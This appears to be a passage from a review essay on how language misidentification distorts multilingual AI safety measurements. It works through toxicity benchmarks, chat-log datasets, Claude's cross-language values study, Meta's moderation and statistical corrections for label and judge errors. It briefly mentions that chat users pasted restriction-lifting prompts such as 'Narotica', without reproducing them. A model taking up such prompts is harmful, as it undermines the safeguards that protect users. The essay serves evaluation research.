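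A developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to how safe a model is in each language, though readers may assume that it is equally safe in all the languages listed. Neither model in the joint exercise officially supported Cantonese or Telugu, but both accepted prompts in them. Canada's institute argued that a model without thorough testing in Telugu should reply that it does not understand the language, but the two models almost never did.

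Official support for a language doesn't guarantee equal treatment of its users either. The developers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 emphasise both their many languages and their safety training. Yoon and colleagues found that this training reduced harmful answers by similar amounts in each language they tested, but reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. A developer who reported only the drop in harmful answers would have good evidence of similar safety gains across languages, but would omit the unequal loss of helpfulness.

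Most safety research gives readers no way to check such claims. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Röttger and colleagues, which found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Another 2025 review, by Yong and colleagues, found that researchers had neglected even languages with plenty of text.

Tests in other languages often give only the name of the language. The Canadian team specified Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, so a proficient reader knows exactly what to look for in the prompts. But MultiJail and the test by Yoon and colleagues each have a single row for "Arabic", which leaves the variety as unclear as in the table by Neuwinger and colleagues.

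## Safety figures drawn from web text, chat logs and moderation systems

Some safety figures come from web pages and chat messages, where a program usually labels the language of each text. Mislabelling is most likely to affect these figures, but they are still useful because they come from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

### Toxic web pages in 17 languages

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, tested how readily models continue a toxic text. They define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion, so polite instructions for making a weapon would not count. The test has four steps:

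1. The team collected more than 100 million documents from mC4 and The Pile, another large collection of text that is mostly English.
2. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, gave every document a score from 0 to 1.
3. For each of 17 languages, the team drew 6,250 documents from each quarter of that scale, or 25,000 in all. It cut each document in half and used the first half as a prompt.
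4. Models wrote ten continuations of each prompt, and Perspective API scored those as well. A model's average toxicity is the mean of these scores.

The team ran its 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language to save computing time. It concluded that toxicity is higher in languages with less available text. The table gives the average toxicity of three multilingual models.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
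|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

"Low-resource" is relative here, because all 17 languages that Perspective API supports have plenty of text. The team left out truly low-resource languages because no toxicity detector covered them. By the classification the team used, the low group seems to contain only Indonesian, so the right-hand column may describe one language. The trend also depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced at least one toxic continuation for 26% of prompts in the high group, 29% in the medium group and 27% in the low group.

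Most of the non-English prompts appear to have kept the language labels that the CLD3 program assigned them in mC4. The paper does not describe any check of those labels or of the language of the models' continuations.

Other prompts were labelled with the language that a translation system was asked to produce. mC4 excludes pages containing words from a list of obscenities, and in nine of the languages fewer than 0.01% of the remaining documents were toxic. To add toxic text in those languages, Jain and colleagues machine-translated about 70,000 toxic documents into Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish.

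The paper describes the translations as only 16.8% of the dataset, but they are nearly a third of the 225,000 prompts in those nine languages. They were also meant to supply the toxic end of the scale. If they all fell in its upper half, they would make up about 62% of the prompts there. In that case, the mild Czech prompts would be web pages that CLD3 labelled, and most of the toxic ones would be translations.

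The toxicity scores of the originals and the translations had a correlation of 0.73, which the team takes as a sign that a small amount of translated text need not be a problem. But almost half of the variation in the translations' scores remains unexplained, and the correlation does not indicate whether the output was in the right language.

The three models in the table were most toxic in Hindi and Czech, but both results have weaknesses. The Czech prompts were partly translated. The Hindi prompts came from the web, and Kreutzer and colleagues found in their audit of mC4 that about a fifth of the sampled sentences labelled Hindi were in another language.

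### Why mC4's average error rate does not apply

The audit's average wrong-language rates for mC4 don't describe these prompts, so they can't be used to correct the test. The average with every language weighted equally is 16.0%, which is far higher than expected for French or Japanese because the audit included so many tiny corpora. The average weighted by size is 2.3%, but it depends mostly on English and a few other very large languages. Both rates also count single sentences, while the prompts are half-documents of about 400 tokens.

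Mislabelled pages may also be much more common among the documents the team selected for toxicity than in the corpus as a whole. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose mC4 has 5 million documents labelled Czech, 1% of which are really in English, and the obscenity filter checks each page against the word list for its labelled language. Suppose the filter leaves one in 20,000 of the Czech pages toxic, or about 250. It misses abuse in the 50,000 English pages because it checks them only for Czech words, so one in 200 of them is toxic, or another 250. Half of the toxic documents labelled Czech would then be in English, even though 99% of all documents labelled Czech are in Czech.

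Nobody has checked whether this happened. Someone who reads Czech could find out in an afternoon by reading a few hundred of the most toxic prompts.

Such a reader would also find some borderline cases, because much of the toxic text on the web is pornographic spam. When the team ran Llama Guard, a program that classifies unsafe text, on the English prompts, it classified 94% of the unsafe ones as sexual content. One of the two Indonesian examples printed in the paper describes a pornographic video, with several English words left in the text.

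Jain and colleagues favour web text, arguing that translated prompts can lose the cultural nuance of an insult. Their web prompts drew more toxicity from models than RTP-LX, a set of prompts that people had translated and adapted for 28 languages. They also drew more than messages from WildChat, a collection of real chats. But WildChat is mostly English and the team machine-translated its messages, so that comparison is weak evidence about real chats in other languages. The team acknowledges that web pages may not resemble what people type to a chatbot.

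### How chat logs get their languages

Three public collections of conversations come closer to real use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where anyone could try 25 models for free. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats that users allowed to be published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the newest, contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. All three teams relied on language identification (LID) tools.

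| Collection | Conversations | Tool and unit | Languages reported | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | Polyglot, one label per conversation | 154 | 78% of turns |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | lingua-py, one label per turn | 68 | 53% of turns |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | lingua-py, per message, then combined | 95 | 62% of conversations |

The number of languages reported depends heavily on how they are counted. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in their million conversations, while Zhao and colleagues list 65 for the same data. For their own collection, Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts, and a similar cut-off may explain much of the difference.

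Even that cut-off is weak protection against false positives. WildChat has 2.64 million turns, so a tool that mislabelled one message in 26,000 as a given language would find 100 messages in that language even if nobody had used it. Few LID tools have an error rate that low on short messages for every language they cover.

Chat logs contain very little data for some languages. Six languages account for 85% of WildChat's turns. The other 62 share about 388,000 turns, and the smallest may have just over 100. In ShareChat, English and Japanese make up 80% of the conversations, which leaves an average of about 310 for each of the other 93 languages. Some of these must have far fewer, because others have thousands.

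Giving each conversation, or even each turn, a single language label also hides much of how people mix languages. Zhao and colleagues found that users often alternate between languages. In one example, a user writes in Chinese to ask for an English dialogue between a student and a psychologist. Either label for that turn would be wrong for half of the exchange. If the English dialogue were harmful, it would be unclear whether to count it as a failure in Chinese or in English.

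WildChat includes each user's country and browser languages, which researchers can use to partly check its language labels. A message labelled Yoruba from a Nigerian address is probably in Yoruba. If a message with that label comes from a Moscow address and a browser set to Russian, someone should read it before counting it. Dent and colleagues want LID tools to use this kind of context, but researchers can also apply it to the published data without changing the tool.

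Label errors matter much less for studies of English. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) examines hostility towards chatbots in the 777,453 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations labelled English. Its list of hostile expressions is in English, so it would detect little hostility in a Portuguese conversation mislabelled as English, but a few thousand such conversations would hardly change a rate calculated from so many. In a study of Yoruba, a few thousand mislabelled English conversations could outnumber the real Yoruba ones many times over.

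### What the flag rates can show

None of the three collections comes with a headline figure for safety by language. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of user turns and 6.6% of chatbot turns as toxic. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5%. Zheng and colleagues break these down by type of harm and, for attempts to get around safeguards, by model. Yan and colleagues report rates by platform. But LMSYS-Chat-1M includes a language label and a moderation result for every conversation, so anyone can produce a table of flag rates by language in a few minutes, though it would be hard to interpret even if the language labels were perfect.

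The detectors work better in English, so a low flag rate in Thai might mean that the detector missed more of the harmful text. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of OpenAI's moderation tool on two sets of translated prompts. Its F1 was 83 in English and 67 in the other languages on MultiJail, and 58 and 22 on XSafety.

A few users can also greatly affect the rates. Many WildChat users pasted in ready-made English prompts meant to make the model drop its restrictions. The most common, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. In a language with 150 messages, one person who pasted such a prompt 18 times would account for 12% of the messages.

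The mix of models also affects safety figures from chat logs, a problem that translated tests avoid. Toxic responses in WildChat fell sharply after OpenAI updated its model in June 2023, so a language whose speakers mostly arrived after the update would look safer.

ShareChat's toxicity figures depend more directly on language labels. One of its two toxicity detectors, Detoxify, supports only a few languages, so Yan and colleagues ran it only on turns that lingua-py had labelled as one of them. If lingua-py labels a short English insult as Danish, Detoxify never scores it. Because insults are often short, this filter may remove toxic messages more often than harmless ones, which would lower the measured toxicity rate.

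The logs are better evidence of what kinds of harm people seek. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard, a program that detects unsafe prompts and responses in 17 languages, on 1.47 million translated examples and 430,000 real ones from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The most common harms were non-violent crime and hate in the translated set, but sex crimes and sexual content in the real chats. This agrees with WildChat's own figures, in which 89% of the user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual.

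A model could handle translated questions about fraud equally well in Hindi and English and still differ between the two languages on the requests it gets most. The real chats don't represent users fairly either. WildChat let people chat anonymously, and its builders think this attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required an account. They also expect that many users worked in technology, because the service ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

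### Claude's values in 20 languages

Companies that run chatbots have much larger chat logs than those available publicly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported how three Claude models respond to subjective questions in the 20 most common languages on the company's website. The study covers 309,815 conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of language and model.

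A program based on Claude marked each of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then reduced the values to four scales, based on which ones tend to occur together. One scale runs from warmth to rigor, and another from deference, or accommodating what the user wants, to caution about possible harm. The analysis adjusts for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

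Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

These results don't measure harm. The scale closest to safety, which runs from deference to caution, was one of the two that varied least between languages. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The study doesn't claim that Claude is equally safe in 20 languages, and the small differences in caution don't show that it is.

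With about 15,000 conversations per language, chance makes the average position on a scale uncertain by only about 0.01 standard deviations, while the differences between models were often at least ten times as large. Errors that a larger sample would not reduce are a greater concern, and they could enter in two places.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, labelled the values in the responses. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, the Hindi responses will look warmer than they are. Anthropic tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, according to The Decoder, does not rule out some remaining bias.

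The other is the language of the conversation, and Anthropic's article does not explain how the company determined it. All 20 languages are widely used, so most labels are probably right, but there could still be errors in the less common ones. Suppose a language makes up 0.5% of traffic and a tool wrongly gives its label to 0.1% of all other conversations. About one in six conversations with that label would then be in another language, or roughly 830 in a sample of 5,000. Because every language has the same sample size, readers could not tell from the results which ones are affected.

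LID tools often miss Hindi when people type it in Latin letters or mix in English. If these conversations were labelled English or left out, the "Hindi" result describes mainly people who type in Devanagari, who may write more formally. All varieties of Arabic are again grouped in a single row. Anthropic could address much of this by publishing how it assigned the labels and having readers of each language check a few hundred, if its privacy rules allow it.

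### Moderation that depends on the language

On social media, a wrong language label can affect whether a post stays up, because platforms usually use the language to choose which classifier scores the post and which human reviewer reads it.

The best-known case is Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The consultancy BSR, which reviewed it at Meta's request, reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and left up too much Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, though it later introduced one.

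BSR also found that Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and recommended that Meta route posts by dialect. It thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on reviewers' decisions and so would repeat their mistakes. The label "Arabic" was correct but too broad to match these posts with reviewers who could understand them, so even an LID tool that identified Arabic perfectly would not prevent this problem.

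The case is good evidence that dialect can matter in practice, and no set of translated prompts in Standard Arabic would have revealed this. It is weaker evidence of how much dialect mattered, because the classifiers, Meta's rules on banned organisations and the choice of reviewers all affected the outcome, and BSR's public report does not give separate error rates for each dialect.

Similar problems occur in other moderation systems. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, find that toxicity detectors perform unevenly across dialects and scripts, and that filters can remove harmless dialect, idioms or reclaimed slurs. Some systems translate every post into English to avoid needing separate classifiers for each language. Dan and colleagues warn that translation can add or hide toxicity, especially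 when a post is in dialect or mixes languages.

The language label can determine how Perspective API scores a post. The API uses one model for most languages but separate ones for German and Portuguese, and it does not support Galician. GlotLID labels nearly all sentences that are valid in both Galician and Portuguese as Portuguese, so a platform that combined the two tools would score a Galician post labelled this way with the Portuguese model. A post that GlotLID recognised as Galician would have no supported model.

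The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation and the number of their human moderators for each official EU language. These reports cover real posts, including slang and local insults that no translated test would contain. But a platform can calculate an error rate for Maltese only from the posts it has identified as Maltese. If its tool labels a Maltese post as Italian, any mistake in moderating that post counts towards the Italian figure. The requirement does not cover Arabic or Hebrew, which are not official EU languages.

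## How label errors change a measured safety gap

Each row in a results table gives the rate for all items labelled as a given language, including any that are actually in another language. If some items labelled L are in English, the row's rate is a weighted average of the rates for L and English, and the error can be calculated from that. No published study appears to have corrected the language labels in a safety evaluation and then measured the gap again. The size of the effect on a safety gap is therefore calculated rather than observed, and the example below uses invented rates.

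### A mixed row is a weighted average

A model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts in English and 20% of prompts in a language L, so the true gap is 18 points. An evaluator has 1,000 prompts labelled L, but 600 are in L and 400 are in English.

| | In L | In English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| Safe response | 480 | 392 | 872 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

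The measured rate for L is 12.8%, and the measured gap is 10.8 points. In general,

*m* = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *c*

where *m* is the measured rate, *w* the in-language rate, *r* the true rate in L, and *c* the rate among the contaminants, meaning the items in other languages. If the contaminants are ordinary English prompts, the measured gap is simply the true gap multiplied by *w*, here 0.6 × 18.

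If only 10% of the items are in L, the measured rate falls to 3.8% and the gap to 1.8 points. This is within a parity margin of 2 points, although the model is ten times as likely to give an unsafe response in L as in English. With these rates, the gap falls within the margin whenever less than about 11% of the items are in L. Readers have found web corpora with that little text in the labelled language, but few evaluators would use such a prompt set without noticing.

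Milder contamination is enough to bring the measured gap within the margin when the true gap is only slightly wider than the margin. If L's true rate were 5%, the true gap would be 3 points, and the measured gap for a row with 60% of its items in L would again be 1.8 points. Adding more prompts from the same source doesn't help, because it narrows the interval around the wrong number.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) addresses a general version of this question: if a program treats groups equally when their labels contain errors, what can we conclude about how it treats the true groups? In this example, an evaluator can conclude very little without also knowing the in-language rate.

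### Contaminants that are not English

Contamination can also widen a gap. The next table keeps 60% of the items in L and changes the rest.

| The other 40% of items | Unsafe rate among them | Measured rate for L | Measured gap from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 12.8% | 10.8 points |
| A less safe language | 35% | 26% | 24 points |
| Noise scored as safe | 0% | 12% | 10 points |
| Noise scored as unsafe | 100% | 52% | 50 points |

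The error in the measured rate is (1 − *w*) × (*c* − *r*), so it depends on the share of contaminants and how far their rate is from L's. If the two rates are equal, the measured rate is correct even if many labels are wrong.

A related language is often a more likely contaminant than English. Meister and colleagues found that many of their tool's remaining errors were between closely related languages, including 31,105 lines confused between Indonesian and Standard Malay. A model may have similar weaknesses in both languages, in which case confusing them would change the measured rate very little, but evaluators cannot assume this without testing the model in both.

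Noise has the widest range of effects because its effect depends entirely on the scoring rule. In the test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, the judge labelled 53.8% of one Qwen model's answers in Odia "ambiguous". Counting those answers as unsafe instead of safe would raise the model's unsafe-response rate in Odia by 53.8 points. Scoring noise as safe makes the mistake that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) warns platforms against, which is treating a safety system's silence in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

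Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that mistakes about who belongs to which group, like these label errors, usually shrink the measured difference between the groups if the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives this rule and notes that it has exceptions. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, which reviews research on workers' exposure, points out that the rule can fail when there are more than two groups. The less safe language in the table is such a third group, so an evaluator who finds label errors can't assume that the true gap is at least as wide as the measured one.

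Two low-resource languages can also contaminate each other's data. Suppose 60% of the data under each label is in the correct language and 40% is in the other, and the true rates are 20% and 35%. The measured rates are then 26% and 29%, so a true gap of 15 points appears as 3. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of correctly labelled data under the two labels, so it is zero when both shares are 50%.

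### The formula on real data

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied the same problem in car insurance. US insurers often don't know their customers' race, so an auditor checking for discrimination may have to infer it from names and addresses. The team took records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, also inferred it with a program, and matched each voter to the average monthly premium for someone of that age and gender in the same postal area.

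Of the voters the program labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. Of those it labelled White, 86% were White and 11% were Black. When voters were grouped by stated race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their stated race and then compared the groups by inferred race. The gap fell to $1.71, the same figure the weighted-average formula gives from their counts.

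The gap in matched premiums by inferred race, however, was $3.42, wider than the true gap. The program relies partly on address, so it tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, and premiums also vary by neighbourhood. The people it mislabelled were therefore not typical of their own group. Adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment narrowed the gaps to $1.74 by stated race and $2.27 by inferred race, but the gap by inferred race was still exaggerated.

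The effect is probably unusually strong in these data, because every premium is a local average and location is also one of the program's main clues. But the data show that real label errors can push a gap in the opposite direction from what mixing alone would cause.

### Errors that depend on the answer

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example in which label errors make a 40-point gap in approval rates look like a 100-point gap. A bank approves every loan in a rich neighbourhood and none in a poor one, and both neighbourhoods have the same number of applicants. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure 100% for A and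 0% for B.

A language identification (LID) filter can cause a similar error when it discards short refusals more often than long harmful answers. Suppose a model gives 900 short refusals and 100 long harmful answers in L, so the true rate of harmful answers is 10%. The evaluator keeps only the responses that a LID tool labels as L, and the tool recognises 70% of the refusals and 95% of the harmful answers.

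| | Responses in L | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 900 | 630 |
| Long harmful answers | 100 | 95 |
| Harmful share | 10% | 13.1% |

If the model is equally unsafe in English, where the tool makes almost no mistakes, the evaluator will report a false gap of about 3 points. The error comes from the 275 responses that the filter removed, so a proficient reader who checked only the responses that passed would find an in-language rate of 100% and miss the problem.

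The filter multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the recognition rate for harmful answers divided by the rate for refusals, here 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. The effect reverses if the tool recognises harmful answers less often than refusals, for example because they contain many English technical terms. Swapping the two recognition rates gives a measured harmful rate of 7.6%. A stock refusal can have a much larger effect. If 600 of the 900 refusals are the same sentence, and the tool mislabels that sentence but recognises all the other refusals, the measured rate is 24%.

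Two equally safe models can get different results from the same filter if one writes longer refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), 998 refusals ranged from 6 to 95 words, and one training method produced much longer refusals than another. If a second model's refusals were long enough for the tool to recognise 95% of them, its measured rate of harmful answers would be the correct 10%, while the model with short refusals would show 13.1%. Training a model to explain its refusals could therefore make it seem safer in L without changing how often it gives harmful answers.

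In a chat log, responses that the tool fails to recognise usually get another language's label. Suppose the 275 lost responses are all labelled as a related language M, which has 1,000 correctly labelled responses and the same true rate of 10%. M then has 105 harmful answers among 1,275 responses, or 8.2%, so the two languages appear almost 5 points apart even though their true rates are identical.

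Raising the tool's confidence threshold can make this worse. A stricter filter might keep 40% of the short refusals and 90% of the long answers, which would leave 360 refusals and 90 harmful answers. The measured rate would be 20%, twice the true rate. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications, where they inferred race from location and compared the results with the race applicants reported. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applications left without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overestimate of the racial gap in approvals grew.

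Another method gave each mortgage application a fractional weight for each group instead of a single label. This used all the data but underestimated the gap. An evaluator could use a language identification (LID) tool's probabilities in the same way, but the mortgage results are no reason to expect that to remove the error.

### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the weighted average gives the true rate in L:

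*r* = (*m* − (1 − *w*) × *c*) / *w*

For the row with 60% of its items in L, this is (12.8 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = 20%. For the row with 10%, it is (3.8 − 0.9 × 2) / 0.1, again 20%. The correction assumes that:

- the in-language rate comes from a random sample of these particular items, since a rate from another corpus may not apply
- the evaluator knows how often the contaminants led to unsafe responses
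- the items in L under the label are typical of L
- the judge is equally accurate on the items in L and on the contaminants.

Even when all of this holds, dividing by *w* also magnifies the sampling error. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for 500 items, treating *w* and *c* as known exactly. The last column shows the margin if readers check every item and delete the contaminants.

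| In-language rate | Measured rate | Corrected rate | Rate after deleting contaminants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.8% ± 2.9 | 20% ± 4.9 | 20% ± 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.8% ± 1.7 | 20% ± 17 | 20% ± 11 |

Deleting the contaminants is more precise than the correction, even though it leaves only 300 or 50 items, and it requires no guess about *c*. The correction is therefore mainly useful for collections too large to read in full, such as chat logs.

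The in-language rate, *w*, is also uncertain. If readers check 100 items and find 60 in L, the 95% interval for *w* runs from about 50% to 69%, and this uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 18% to 24%. If they find 10 in L, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 12% to 35%.

Readers can avoid estimating *c* by checking the unsafe and safe responses separately. In the first example, 94% of the items with unsafe responses were in L, but only 55% of those with safe responses were. Multiplying these shares by the 128 unsafe and 872 safe items recovers the 120 and 480 items in L, and therefore the 20% rate. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) supports this approach. It studies medical prediction programs whose users had to infer patients' race, and proves that the error in a group's measured rate depends on the average label error in two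 sets of patients, those who count towards the rate and those who do not. The labels' overall accuracy does not show how the error differs between these sets.

### Correcting the judge as well

A safety judge makes mistakes too, and the standard correction for those looks similar. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula:

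true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A safety judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it detects, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it labels harmless. If the judge detects only half of the harmful answers in L but never flags a harmless one, a true harmful-answer rate of 20% is measured as 10%. The formula recovers the true rate by dividing 10% by the sensitivity, 0.50, to get 20%.

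Both corrections come from a weighted average. To correct for label errors, the evaluator uses the known mix of languages to solve for the rate in one of them. The correction for judge errors starts from how the judge classifies harmful and harmless answers, which is known, and solves for the mix of the two.

Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The formula lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4% but raises the standard error from about 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 women without HIV. Checking a judge or language labels on a small sample can likewise add more uncertainty than the safety test itself.

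The formula and the correction for label errors can also give impossible answers, such as a negative rate, when their inputs don't fit the data. If an evaluator measures 12% in the row with 60% of its items in L and assumes that the contaminants' rate is 35%, the corrected rate is −3.3%. Either the contaminants' rate is below 35% or the in-language rate is wrong. The inputs can still be wrong when the answer is plausible.

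*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting AI evaluations with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using a sample of human-graded answers to measure the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested using a single set of judge error rates to correct two models' scores. On biology exam questions, the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and the shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations where a weak judge's accuracy differed greatly between the two models, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

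Fiedler compared models, not languages. But an evaluator who measured a judge's errors in English and applied them to L would run the same risk, because the judge's agreement with human graders varied so much between languages in the AI institutes' joint exercise.

When the labels and the judge are both unreliable, the order of the corrections matters. If 40% of the items labelled L are actually in English, and the judge is perfect in English but misses half the harm in L, the measured rate is 6.8%. Removing the English items' contribution first gives 10%, and then correcting for the judge gives 20%. Applying L's judge correction to the whole row first would give 21.3%, because it would also inflate the English items' contribution.

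The calculation is less reliable if the same items cause both kinds of error, for example because short, mixed text is hard for both the LID tool and the judge. Epidemiologists call such errors dependent. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* explains that the direction and size of the bias from dependent errors depend on how the errors arise and on the true effect.

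### Bounds when the contaminants are unknown

An evaluator who knows nothing about the contaminants can still calculate the range that must contain the true rate. If none of them led to an unsafe response, all the measured harm came from L, and the true rate is *m*/*w*. If all of them did, the true rate is (*m* − (1 − *w*))/*w*, or zero if that is negative. The table applies these formulas to the row with a measured rate of 12.8% and 60% of its items in L, ignoring sampling error.

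| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Possible true rate in L |
|---|---|
| The contaminants' rate is 2% | 20% |
| The contaminants' rate is between 2% and 10% | 14.7% to 20% |
| Nothing about the contaminants | 0% to 21.3% |
| Nothing about the contaminants, or about the L items they replaced | 0% to 52.8% |

Wastvedt and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of plausible label errors, as in the second row. The range can be only as narrow as the evaluator can justify, and a rate taken from English is hard to justify if readers have not confirmed that the contaminants are in English.

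The upper bound matters most for a parity claim. If English has a rate of 2% and the margin is 2 points, L's true rate must be no higher than 4%. A measured rate of 3.8% guarantees this only if at least 95% of the items are in L. If only 10% are, L's true rate could be as high as 38% with the same measured rate.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that the remaining L items are typical. Suppose an evaluator asked for 1,000 prompts in L and 400 came out in English. If the model would have failed on all 400 missing L prompts, the failure rate on the intended set could be as high as 52.8%. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski studied both situations in 1995. According to *Skip sequencing* (2008), they used the term "contaminated sampling" when errors are unrelated to the true answer and "corrupted sampling" when they might be related. In both cases, useful bounds require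 an upper limit on the share of errors.

The bounds are tighter when the evaluator knows which prompts are mislabelled. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the formula for a difference between two rates when each unusable result is identified. Once readers have flagged the 400 English prompts, the evaluator can count 120 unsafe responses among the other 600. The unsafe rate on the intended 1,000 prompts must then be between 12% and 52%, so the gap from English is between 10 and 50 percentage points. That range is still very wide, but it rules out parity, which was not possible with the unflagged data.

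### Text that the tool does not recognise

The correction removes contaminants from a row, but it can't add the text in language L that the LID tool missed. If the missed text differs from the text the tool recognised, the corrected rate will be wrong however carefully readers check the labels.

Suppose half of the messages in L are formal and half are informal, and the model gives unsafe responses to 10% of the formal ones and 30% of the informal ones. The true rate is again 20%. A LID tool recognises 90% of the formal messages but only 30% of the informal ones, so three-quarters of the L messages it finds are formal, and the unsafe response rate among those it finds is 15%. If English makes up 40% of the row, the measured rate is 9.8%. Even if the correction removes the effect of the English perfectly, it gives 15%, which is five percentage points below the true rate. Finding the rest of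 the error would require checking L messages that the tool labelled as something else.

In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) measured this kind of selection in English. They ran four LID tools on 20,000 tweets whose wording was strongly associated with either African-American or White neighbourhoods in the US. Nearly all the tweets were in English. The table shows the share that Twitter's own tool labelled as English.

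| Length of tweet | African-American wording | White wording |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| 6 to 10 words | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| 11 to 15 words | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Over 15 words | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Keeping only the tweets labelled English would undercount the shortest African-American messages by 27% relative to the White ones. Requiring high confidence would not have solved the problem, because langid.py labelled "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), an earlier study of the same kind of data, found that the more African-American features a tweet had, the more likely the tools were to label it as another language.

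These tools are old, and newer ones may do better on English. But LID tools are trained on far less varied text for many low-resource languages, so the difference between recognised and missed text could easily be larger in those languages. The tweets show only that tools recognise some kinds of writing more often than others. This distorts a safety rate only if the model also behaves differently on the two kinds, which nobody seems to have measured for low-resource languages.

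Studies of bias in toxicity detectors have a related weakness. The detectors tend to rate African-American English as more toxic, but researchers usually don't know which dialect a tweet's author speaks. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates the dialect from the tweet's words with a statistical model, so tweets with few distinctive features may end up in the wrong group. The measured bias would then reflect tweets in the most recognisable dialect better than dialect speakers' tweets as a whole.

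Text in L that was labelled as another language is fairly easy to look for. Foroutan and colleagues found that their tool usually mistook a language for fewer than five others, mostly ones with plenty of text. When a test asks for answers in L, a reader can therefore start with the discarded responses labelled as one of those languages.

### What corrections did to a mathematics test

The closest published case in which researchers corrected a multilingual test and measured the gap again is in mathematics. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French, a surprisingly large gap for a language with so much text.

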